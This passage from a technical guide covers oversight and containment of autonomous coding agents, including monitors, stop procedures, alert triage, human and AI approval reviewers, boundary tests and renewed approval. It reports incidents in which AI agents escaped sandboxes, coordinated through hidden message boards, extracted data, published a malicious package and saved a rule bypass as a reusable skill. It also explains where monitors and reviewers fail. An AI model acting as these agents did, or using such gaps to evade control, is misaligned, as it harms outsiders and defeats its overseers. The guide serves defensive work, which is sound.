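But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done. A monitor should do well on the case that prompted its developers to improve it, so the result is much weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of incident. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the July agents too, and for the coding agent even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about ten false pages a day.

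"More than a day" is also imprecise. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and OpenAI doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the page. The page might have come almost immediately after the agents reached the internet, or two days later.

A page might not have stopped them either, because the responders on 27 June saw the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rules for responding to a page may therefore matter as much as the better monitor. A more convincing test would run the monitor on incidents its developers had not seen, mixed with a realistic amount of ordinary work, and count both false alarms and misses.

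### Who can stop a run, and how

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

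The second rule requires responders to pause unless they have proof that continuing is safe. They no longer need proof of danger to justify a pause.

OpenAI is still developing its severity levels, but has said that a run may trigger escalation if it tries to get round a boundary, coordinates with other runs without authorisation, or gets past another organisation's security controls. The company could use similar levels for the coding agent.

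| Level | Example | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for an unapproved package | Block and record | Staff, in a daily check |
| 2 | Three blocked connections to unknown addresses in one run | Pause the run | On-call engineer |
| 3 | Use of a decoy password, or unrelated runs exchanging files | Halt the run and every run that shares its host or repository; page staff | Security lead |
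| 4 | Contact with an outside system, control of a host, or loss of logging | Halt all runs and close the gateway | Incident lead |

Raftari proposes a more formal version, in which software would keep estimating the probability of a boundary breach from signals such as repeated failure, probing, new privileges and loss of logging. Above one threshold it would pause the run for review, and above a higher one it would stop all related runs. The company would set both thresholds before the run started. Few companies have enough data to estimate such a probability well, so fixed rules like those in the table are more practical for now. Raftari's advice to set limits in advance also applies to fixed rules, because people find it harder to stop valuable work once it is under way.

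Any on-call engineer should be able to halt any run without asking for permission, because a mistaken halt loses little work. If the company stopped all 70 or so runs and lost their work, it would lose about 3.5% of a day's output, assuming the runs were halfway through on average. An hour's pause would lose another 4%. Restarting should require approval from the security lead after a level 3 alert and from the incident lead after a level 4 alert.

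Dehghantanha lists the main ways to stop an agent, which the company can apply in this order:

1. Close the gateway and egress proxy to the affected runs, so that nothing more can leave.
2. Revoke their credentials.
3. Freeze the queue, so that no new runs start.
4. Pause the sandboxes, save a copy of their contents as evidence, and then shut them down.

None of these steps should depend on the agent's cooperation, and staff should not wait for it to finish a risky task before taking them. The stop controls also need their own accounts and machines that the agent can't access. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, because an incident can involve many runs at once.

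Stopping the runs may not remove everything the models set up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories the models had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The company should search for new accounts, files and scheduled jobs before it restarts any run.

### What an agent can do in an hour

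OpenAI's two 30-minute periods add up to an hour. At 10 actions a minute, one run of the coding agent can take 600 actions in that time.

| Delay before the stop | Actions by one run | Actions by 70 simultaneous runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 70 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 700 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 21,000 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 42,000 |
| 5½ hours, as on 19 July | 1,000 (the run finishes) | 231,000, as new runs replace finished ones |

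The coding agent's runs last 100 minutes. If alerts were spread evenly over each run, 60% would come in the last hour, too late for the pause to take effect before the run ended. About 42 new runs would also start in the hour before the pause took effect. OpenAI counts the time only from when the monitor surfaces the activity, so if the monitor read each transcript after the run had finished, it could never stop that run.

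Raftari recommends comparing the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent with the shortest time in which the agent could do harm. A response time of an hour would have been quick enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach if an alert had followed soon after the agents reached the internet. It would have been too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. Even a six-second response could be too late to prevent an agent from sending out a password, which may take a single action.

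An alert therefore doesn't protect against a harmful action that the agent can complete quickly and nobody can undo. The company has to make such actions impossible, or have the gateway hold each one until it passes a check. For the coding agent, they include deleting stored data, publishing a package, sending anything to a new address and releasing code to customers. The agent doesn't need the first three for its normal work, so the gateway can block them. Releasing code to customers is the purpose of the agent's work, so the company has to decide who approves each release.

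## Using human review where it can work

Suppose each of the coding agent's 1,000 daily runs ends in one proposed change. Merge control holds every change until a person approves it. If a careful review takes half an hour, the company needs 500 hours of reviewing a day, or more than 80 people working six hours each. A smaller team would approve changes that nobody had properly read, so the company has to choose which changes to review carefully.

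### Approval, alert review and audit

People can check an agent's work at three points. With approval, the agent can't act until someone agrees. With alert review, the agent has already acted or tried to act, and someone decides whether to stop it. In an audit, someone examines a sample of finished runs, which is too late to prevent harm in those runs but can reveal what the other checks miss.

The right check for an action depends on whether the company can undo it, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone could step in before the harm became permanent. The gateway already blocks irreversible actions that the agent doesn't need. If the agent does need one and the harm could be large, a person should approve it first. If the company can undo the action and a reviewer could respond in time, the agent can go ahead and staff can review any alerts. Small, reversible actions need only an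 occasional audit.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Time to step in | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the disposable copy of the code | Yes | Small | Until the run ends | Audit a sample |
| Change a shared test database | Yes, from a backup | Moderate | Hours | Review alerts |
| Add a package to the approved list | Partly | Large | Minutes, because other runs may install it | Approval |
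| Release code to customers | Partly | Very large | Depends on how fast the release spreads | Approval, by two people for sensitive code |
| Send data to a new address | No | Very large | None | Block |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar classification by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it would skip approval for any harmful action it misjudged as safe.

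A fixed threshold can determine whether many actions need human review. An article published by O'Reilly describes a purchasing agent whose gateway rejects any invoice above $50,000 and sends those between $10,000 and $50,000 to a person. Smaller invoices from approved vendors go through without review.

Asking a person to review every action that needs to leave the sandbox would be impractical. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). At that rate, the company's agent would make 72,000 such requests a day. Reviewing them would take 200 hours even at ten seconds each, so the gateway's rules have to decide nearly all of them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises customers to adjust the sandbox boundary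 when too many routine actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to one more scratch folder.

### A day's alerts

Suppose that 10 of the agent's million daily actions are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Time at five minutes each: 1,009 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours

Because there are 100,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means that only one alert in 112 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time.

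The work would take 14 people working six hours a day. If the company had only four, they would get through 288 alerts. If they read alerts in random order, they would see two or three of the nine real ones.

Narrower permissions can shrink the queue. If the sandbox contains most actions safely, the monitor needs to raise alerts only about the 72,000 that would leave it. That means 72 false alerts if the false alarm rate stays the same. The rate might well rise, because requests to leave a sandbox look more suspicious than ordinary edits. The calculation also assumes that all ten harmful actions involve leaving the sandbox. If the agent hides a flaw in its proposed change, someone would have to catch it when reviewing the change.

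Better triage also helps, but it can miss more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for the coding agent Claude Code. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks those flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

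A second stage with the same effect on the company's alerts would remove 95% of the false ones and 11% of the real ones.

| Set-up | False alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Hours of work | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 | 1 |
| Alerts only for actions leaving the sandbox | 72 | 9 | 11% | 7 | 1 |
| Second triage stage | 47 | 8 | 15% | 5 | 2 |
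| Both | 3 | 8 | 70% | 1 | 2 |

The second stage misses one more harmful action a day. The four overworked reviewers would still be better off with it, because they would see all eight remaining real alerts. OpenAI made a similar choice for its code-review agent, accepting somewhat more misses because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

But the share of alerts that are real is a poor measure of safety. If narrower permissions made five of the ten harmful actions impossible, that share would fall even though the company would be safer.

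Audits can find some of what the monitor misses. Checking 1,000 random actions a day would be almost useless, because the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including the one missed action. Checking 30 complete runs a day would give a 3% chance each day of finding such an action, and a 60% chance of finding at least one within 30 days, if the auditor recognised it.

### How people handle approval prompts

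All of these figures assume that a person who sees a harmful action will recognise it. Recent evidence suggests that people often don't.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. In addition, 62% of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands.

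Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. About 17% did so when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing manual approval. People protecting their own systems might do better, but they would also see far more than 50 prompts in a working week.

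People did much better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They had few prompts to read, and each described the action in plain language.

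A second group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so fewer, mostly justified prompts were not enough to improve people's decisions. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison with the third group is weaker because Yan recruited some of its members later. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

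Approval may have depended on how helpful an action looked. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% approved an unrequested public post about the user's travels. An agent that oversteps while trying to finish a task will often look helpful.

Knowing about the risks may not make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably better at checking actions. Of these, 61% said they often approved some type without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The answers are self-reported and the sample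 isn't representative, but the results are a reason not to rely on awareness training alone.

Some approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script does.

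Similar problems affect the review of finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to do with an agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Earlier success can also lead people to defer to the machine. In the study's preliminary interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

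AI-written reviews don't necessarily help human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Better approvals

The company should ask fewer questions and make each one specific. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear what an action would do and whether the user could reverse it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired. A "don't ask again" button is therefore a bad way to set the company's policy.

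"Allow this command?" is a poor prompt for someone reviewing the coding agent's request. A better one would be: "Add version 2.4 of this package to the approved list? All 40 repositories could then install it. Its maintainer changed three days ago. Removing it later will not repair software already built with it." The gateway and the package registry can supply these facts without input from the agent.

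Reviewers should decide on evidence of that kind before they read the agent's own explanation. Anthropic hides Claude's messages from its automatic reviewer so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides tool results, which could contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on cases of overstepping. A persuasive explanation can mislead people too. For a code change, the best evidence is usually the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, although this may just be because careful people do both.

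Actions that could do serious harm should need approval from two reviewers. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, both miss 20%. The two should decide without seeing each other's answers, and preferably look at different things. One could read the code while the other checks what the release contains and what it can access. Neither approval should come from an account that the agent could control.

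The company can make time for this by spending less on routine changes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily changes affect logins, payments, the build system or the list of packages. Two half-hour reviews of each would take 100 hours, and three minutes on each of the other 900 would take 45, for a total of 145 hours instead of 500. The sorting should depend on which files changed, because the agent could describe a dangerous change as routine.

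A three-minute review will miss some problems, so even routine changes should reach customers gradually. If the company has 20,000 customers and releases a change to 1% of them for the first day, a fault that appears quickly will affect 200 customers. The company must also be able to restore the previous version. Gradual release doesn't help with a flaw that stays hidden for months, and restoring the old version can't retrieve stolen data.

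Approval must also fail closed. If nobody answers a request by the deadline, it should expire, the action should be blocked and the task should wait for the next shift. Anthropic's system ends the agent's process if it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total and there is no user to ask. A company whose requests keep expiring overnight can hire a night reviewer or run those tasks during the day, but it should not start treating unanswered requests as approved.

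A person's approval should cover only one exact action, as approvals do in Shu's mechanism. When a user overrides a refusal in OpenAI's system, the override applies to one retry of that exact action, and the automatic reviewer still checks the retry.

### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

A reviewer may have plenty of time and still lack the expertise to judge the work, for example if the coding agent rewrites the company's encryption code and nobody on the review team understands encryption well. Even without that gap in expertise, 51% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

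Experts face this problem too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist thought the AI was right that some code lacked a check, but couldn't be certain because they had not read all the code. Another checked an AI reviewer's claim by asking Claude Code. The answer may well have been right, but it relied on a second model's judgement instead of the scientist's.

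The encryption change still has properties that an ordinary engineer can check:

- whether it touches only the files the task requires
- whether it adds a package, a network connection or a new permission
- whether the new code can read 100,000 records that the old code encrypted
- whether the company can go back to the old version without losing data

Passing these checks would rule out many accidents and some sabotage, but it wouldn't show that the encryption is secure, since code with weak encryption can still read old records. The reviewer should be able to answer "I can't judge this", and that answer should block the change until a specialist has looked at it. If the company can't find a specialist, it can use a well-tested encryption package instead of the agent's code. The company can also ask the agent for smaller changes, since 55% of the developers in the same survey found changes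 difficult to review when they were large or spanned several files.

### A second model as first reviewer

A model can review every request without getting tired. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests to leave the sandbox and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, the company's staff would receive 300 questions a day instead of 72,000.

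These reviewers also blocked most of the actions they should have in tests. On artificial test cases, auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. In the experiment where human testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89%. For routine requests, a good model is probably a better first reviewer than a busy person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

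A hurried person adds little to a model's review. Anthropic's model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers blocked only six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have blocked about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands are hard for both people and models.

People can be more useful when asked questions they are better placed to answer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineer who assigned the task could say in seconds whether they meant that.

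Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. This result is encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI doesn't give the exact share flagged, the number of transcripts or the false alarm rate. The test also used a fixed record, so it can't show whether a live agent would have given up after a refusal or looked for another route.

Catching "most" dangerous actions is enough to disrupt an attack with many steps, but not to prevent harm that takes only one. Auto-review interrupts an agent after three refusals in a row. If it has an 80% chance of refusing each dangerous request, independently of the others, it will refuse all three of an agent's requests 51% of the time (0.8³), so at least one gets through in about half of such cases.

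Auto-review also checks only requests to cross a boundary. OpenAI's agents built their message board in a service they had permission to use, so in live operation the reviewer might never have seen their notes. Trębacz and colleagues caution that auto-review is not a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely inside the sandbox.

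Two models can also miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this by planting one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with specialist knowledge of what the code was for, detection across four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the family. A reviewer from a different family may therefore catch more, but the experiments were small, and changing the model doesn't supply missing knowledge about the task. A written specification supplies that knowledge, and if it includes worked examples of, say, the company's rule for rounding payments, ordinary software can test the code against them.

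The O'Reilly article argues against any use of a second model as a judge, because an attacker can fool it the same way as the first. It recommends ordinary code with fixed rules instead. This is better when a rule can express the decision, such as whether a package is on the approved list. But no simple rule can determine whether deleting a particular code branch is what an engineer meant by "clean up old branches". For judgements like this, the article instead recommends limiting the consequences and, above some threshold, asking a person.

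The company can combine these checks by first having the gateway apply fixed rules that the model cannot override. The model can then approve requests whose effects the company can undo, and refuse the rest or refer them to a person. Irreversible actions with serious consequences should go to a person even when the model flags no problem.

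## Testing the boundaries and renewing approval

Someone has to approve the coding agent's design before the agent starts work. The design document describes what the builders intended, which may differ from what they built. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic concluded that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped reveal the open connection sooner.

### Statements that a test can prove wrong

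"No run can reach an outside address, directly or through another service" is a better basis for approval than "The network is secure", because a single connection would prove it false, while the second statement is too vague for any test result to contradict. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that checking a specific safety condition can also be easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a tester can notice an agent's message arriving at an outside server without understanding how the agent got out.

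The company could base its approval on five statements.

| Statement | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| No run can reach an outside address, directly or through another service | From inside the sandbox, try to contact a server the company owns outside, using every service the run can reach | Anything arrives |
| No run can obtain a credential that works outside its task or after it ends | Search a live sandbox for credentials, try each one elsewhere, and try the run's own credential after the run | Any login works |
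| No run can leave anything for another run to read, except a proposed change | Have one run write a unique marker everywhere it can, and have another search for it | The second run finds the marker |
| Nothing leaves the sandbox or enters the main code without a current approval for that exact action | Alter requests after approval, and switch off the policy service and the log store in turn | Any such action takes effect |
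| A halt order stops everything a run has started within one minute | Halt a test run that has started a background program and scheduled a later task | Anything is still running, waiting or able to log in |

The first statement needs two written exceptions, because the agent program has to contact the model provider and the mirror has to fetch approved packages. For the fifth statement, the test run should include a harmless version of Lu's example, a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also lists testing the emergency shutdown as a key action.

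Where possible, a script should take the model's place in these checks. If the coding agent refuses a tester's request to send out a password, the egress proxy has not been tested. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for business agents, reports twelve boundary tests that avoid this problem. In one scenario, a tool result contained a forged administrator override, and a script playing a deceived agent sent the harmful request every time. The results therefore did not depend on whether a particular model would have believed the forgery.

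Each check should leave enough evidence for someone else to repeat it. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation for business agents, calls for a record of the attempted action, the authority behind it, the decision, and proof that the boundary held before the action took effect. The tester replays the action after the authority, policy or state has changed. To test the fourth statement, the company could approve version 2.4 of a package and request it, then remove that version from the approved list and replay the request. The gateway should now block it.

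### Before a run starts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify network isolation before every evaluation. The company can automate this check for each of its 1,000 daily runs. A 20-second check would add only about 0.3% to a 100-minute run.

The first check compares the connections that work with those the run is supposed to have. Raftari also recommends looking for invented names that match real organisations. For the coding agent, the equivalent problem is a database of invented customers in which some email addresses belong to real people.

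The second check is for live credentials. The sandbox should contain only the credential for this run and any decoys, and the previous run's credential should no longer work.

The third is whether the agent can do the task at all. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a challenge can't be solved. Nobody can confirm in advance that every software bug can be fixed, but a script can check that the required package exists and that the service a failing test depends on is still running.

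Some impossible tasks will still reach the agent, so it also needs a permitted way to give up. Raftari proposes explicit actions for reporting that a task is blocked, declining it, asking for review or ending the run, and a forced review after repeated failure. The company has to accept "blocked" as a legitimate result. If the agent program responds by telling the model to try again, the agent has no real way to stop.

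The company could include a few misconfigured tasks with no permitted solution in its tests and see whether the agent gives up or starts looking for a way round the restrictions. Anthropic has added such a task to its pre-release tests, after its earlier audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the 2026 incidents.

Anthropic now recommends that prompts give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than make claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is wrong, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of a simulation. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, although the network controls have to enforce it.

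### While runs are in progress

A connection that was blocked when a run began may open before the run ends. OpenAI is adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls are working. A prober could attempt a forbidden connection from its own sandbox every ten minutes. Each attempt should fail, appear in the log and raise an alert, so it tests three controls at once.

If a gap opened at a random moment, a probe run every ten minutes would find it after five minutes on average, during which the company's agents would take about 3,500 actions. A daily probe would find it after 12 hours on average, during which they would take about 500,000. Both estimates hold only if the probe tests the route that has opened.

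The company also has to check whether the agent's authority has changed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an incident with an agent program that let a model save its own skills. The agent reportedly found an interface that bypassed the rules of its environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the bypass as a reusable skill, which later refinements improved. The coding agent might save working notes in the repository. If later runs treat those notes as instructions, any edit to them should need the same approval as a change to the system prompt.

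Testers sometimes have good reason to let misbehaviour continue. Lu suggests that it may be worth watching what an agent does next if it has escaped an inner sandbox but is still inside a controlled test environment. The company should not do this with production runs, where an unexplained boundary crossing is a reason to halt.

### How long a clean result lasts

After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, an agent reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw in the same service. The three failures were accurate evidence about the routes tried, but they did not prove that the service was sealed.

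A result can also go out of date even if nobody finds a new flaw. OpenAI attributes many accidental gaps to human error, to combinations of unrelated changes over days or weeks, and to people changing a system without realising it matters to security. Suppose the company makes 20 changes a week to the systems around its agent, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of opening a gap. The chance of at least one gap opening after n changes is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

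| Time since a clean test | Changes | Chance of a new gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 80 | 33% |
| 13 weeks | 260 | 73% |

For example, faults had accumulated in Anthropic's training environments. In April, Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration. It required every repaired environment to be recertified before it could enter another training run.

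The company can repeat cheap checks after every change, but a full attack by skilled testers is too expensive to repeat each time. Lu suggests reusing earlier evidence and testing only what has changed, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which findings carry over. Some cases are fairly clear. A new system prompt doesn't alter the firewall, so a scripted test of outside connections should still be valid. A new version of the host's operating system could affect almost every boundary.

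Recorded runs can help the company test changes to the gateway's rules. *agent-risk* (2026) replays such runs through a new check to estimate what it would stop. Its experiments logged about 49,000 episodes with a gate that let everything through, and compared replays with live checks. In these experiments, a stop ended the episode, so the agent could not try something else. The coding agent can often continue after the gateway blocks a request, so the company would also need live tests to see how it responds.

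### Attacks by people and models

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. It recommends testing controls with both people and AI before using those controls. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns training and evaluation, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

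The three agencies would use AI attackers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. OpenAI urges organisations to have AI agents continually try to break the security of their production environments. The agencies' limit is safer for the company, which can run AI attackers against a copy of production that contains invented data, and test production itself with people and narrow scripts. The copy is useful only if it matches production, so the company should compare the two configurations before each exercise.

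A capable model testing a sandbox is itself a risk. The following order combines Anthropic's advice with Lu's principle that outer containment must stay in force when testers relax inner safeguards.

1. Build a second sandbox around the copy, with no internet access, and check it with scripts.
2. Have the model examine the inner sandbox's configuration for weaknesses.
3. Ask it to escape the inner sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
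4. Have a person supervise closely, with a stop control the model can't reach.
5. Afterwards, delete the copy and look for programs, accounts or files that the model has left elsewhere.

The outer sandbox should use different technology from the inner one, so that they don't share a flaw. A separate physical machine with no network connection would be better. The instruction to stop is useful, but the outer sandbox must contain the model even if it ignores that instruction.

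A clean result may also mean that the model doing the testing was weak, refused the job or held back. The company can estimate how good the model is at testing by planting known weaknesses in the copy. If the model finds all ten planted weaknesses, the company can be 95% confident that it finds at least 74% of weaknesses like those. Unknown weaknesses are probably harder to find, so the model will find a smaller share of them.

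The company can reduce this dependence on the tester's skill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators test whether an agent that has compromised a supporting service, such as a package proxy, can reach the internet or other internal networks. The company could give its testers control of the mirror at the start of one exercise and of a host at the start of another. These exercises show what happens after a boundary fails, even if nobody in the company knows how to break it.

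### Raftari's assurance cycle

In September 2026, Raftari drew on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents to propose the Proactive Agent Security Assurance Cycle, which organises such work into five stages: anticipate, constrain, verify, observe and intervene, and learn and reauthorise. Each stage has to produce the evidence needed to approve the next. For example, a run can't start until verification has shown that the planned controls work.

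The proposal also divides the protections into a five-layer Boundary Assurance Stack.

| Layer | Requirement | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Executable scope and safe exit | Software enforces the task's limits, and the agent can give up | A signed list of permitted actions for each run, and a "blocked" result |
| Least capability | Tools, credentials, computing and time fit the task | One repository and 100 minutes |
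| Independent containment | Controls stay outside the agent's reach | Separate gateway, firewall and log store |
| Monitoring behaviour and effects | Monitors examine what happens, across all runs | Alerts when unrelated runs exchange files |
| Response and accountability | Named people can stop runs under rules set in advance | An on-call engineer and an incident lead |

Raftari offers two ways to combine the protections' scores, which range from 0 to 1. One takes the lowest score and the other multiplies them all. If five protections score 0.95 and one scores 0.5, the lowest score is 0.5 and the product is 0.39. The lowest score is more useful here because multiplication treats every protection as essential. Adding a good backup scoring 0.95 would lower the product, even though it makes the system safer. Neither method includes a way to measure the scores.

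Raftari also sets out seven hypotheses.

| | Proposed measure | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Limits enforced by software | Fewer unauthorised outside actions than with written instructions alone |
| H2 | A safe exit after repeated failure | Less probing on unsolved tasks, with little loss on solvable ones |
| H3 | Separate credentials and storage for each run | Less sharing of techniques and targets |
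| H4 | Network rules enforced outside the agent's environment | Resistance to more attacks than a proxy inside it |
| H5 | Monitoring of actions, networks, identities and shared data together | Earlier detection of coordination than from reasoning or infrastructure alerts alone |
| H6 | Stop thresholds set in advance and one incident command | Faster containment than case-by-case decisions |
| H7 | Checks before runs, independent enforcement and continuous monitoring together | Fewer incidents affecting outsiders than with any single control |

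The cycle and the stack are proposals, and Raftari acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework in trials. Evidence that conventional controls did equally well at lower cost would count against the stack. Some layers would need revision if agents routinely bypassed the limits, safe exits made capability tests uninformative, or monitors produced too many false alarms.

H2 would be among the easiest to test. The company could run a few hundred impossible tasks in a test copy, give half the runs a way to give up, and count how often each group probed the boundary. H7 would be much harder to test because real incidents are rare. At Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500, a trial would need about a million runs per set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. Raftari's planned experiments would instead use tasks designed to provoke the problem, including some with planted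 weaknesses and some in a supposedly offline environment that can reach a decoy network.

The company can check its connections and give each run its own credential without waiting for these trials, because the 2026 incidents already provide good reasons for both. There is much weaker evidence that the whole framework works better than a few well-tested controls.

### When an approval ends

Approval should cover one set-up and end when something important about it changes. The company can then keep using the approved set-up without the change, narrow the agent's permissions or tasks, pause runs while someone investigates, or stop the agent and revoke its credentials until a new case is approved.

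| Event | Decision | Needed for renewed approval |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version is available | Continue with the old one | New capability tests and all five checks |
| The provider has already changed the model | Narrow to small, reversible tasks | The same |
| Someone wants a larger computing budget | Continue at the old limit | A new assumed capability level and a review of the controls that depend on it |
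| Someone wants to add a tool | Continue without it | A review of permission combinations and all five checks |
| Refusals or filters have become weaker | Narrow | Proof that no boundary relied on them, and a new estimate of alerts |
| Someone has changed or disabled a boundary control | Pause | Repeat every check that involves it |
| An alert has no explanation | Pause the run and any that share its host or repository | An established cause |
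| A test result exceeds the assumed level | Narrow if removing access is enough; otherwise pause | A design for the higher level |
| One of the five statements fails | Stop | A repair, an attack on the repaired design and a new case |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour, and continuing evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its autonomy. Software can therefore restrict or pause the agent without human approval, but a person should approve any expansion. The approval should expire, perhaps after 90 days, and no new runs should start after that unless someone has renewed it.

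An alert should stay open until someone can explain it in writing, and finding no evidence of harm doesn't count as an explanation. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

After an incident, Raftari would require evidence that the company has fixed the underlying cause as well as the last flaw the agent used. OpenAI's early July repairs would not have met that standard. Lu adds that a restart needs a checked configuration and a review of any saved data that later runs will reuse.

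### The written case for approval

The written case brings the evidence together for the person who has to decide. Drawing on Raftari's proposed records, the company's case for the coding agent should contain:

- the task, model version, agent program and any disabled safeguards
- the assumed capability level for each harm, and the evidence for it
- every tool, credential, network route and computing limit
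- the five statements, their latest test results and what the tests left out
- the monitoring coverage, the stop conditions and the people who can stop a run
- the outsiders a failure could harm, and how the company would notify them
- the expiry date and the events that end approval sooner

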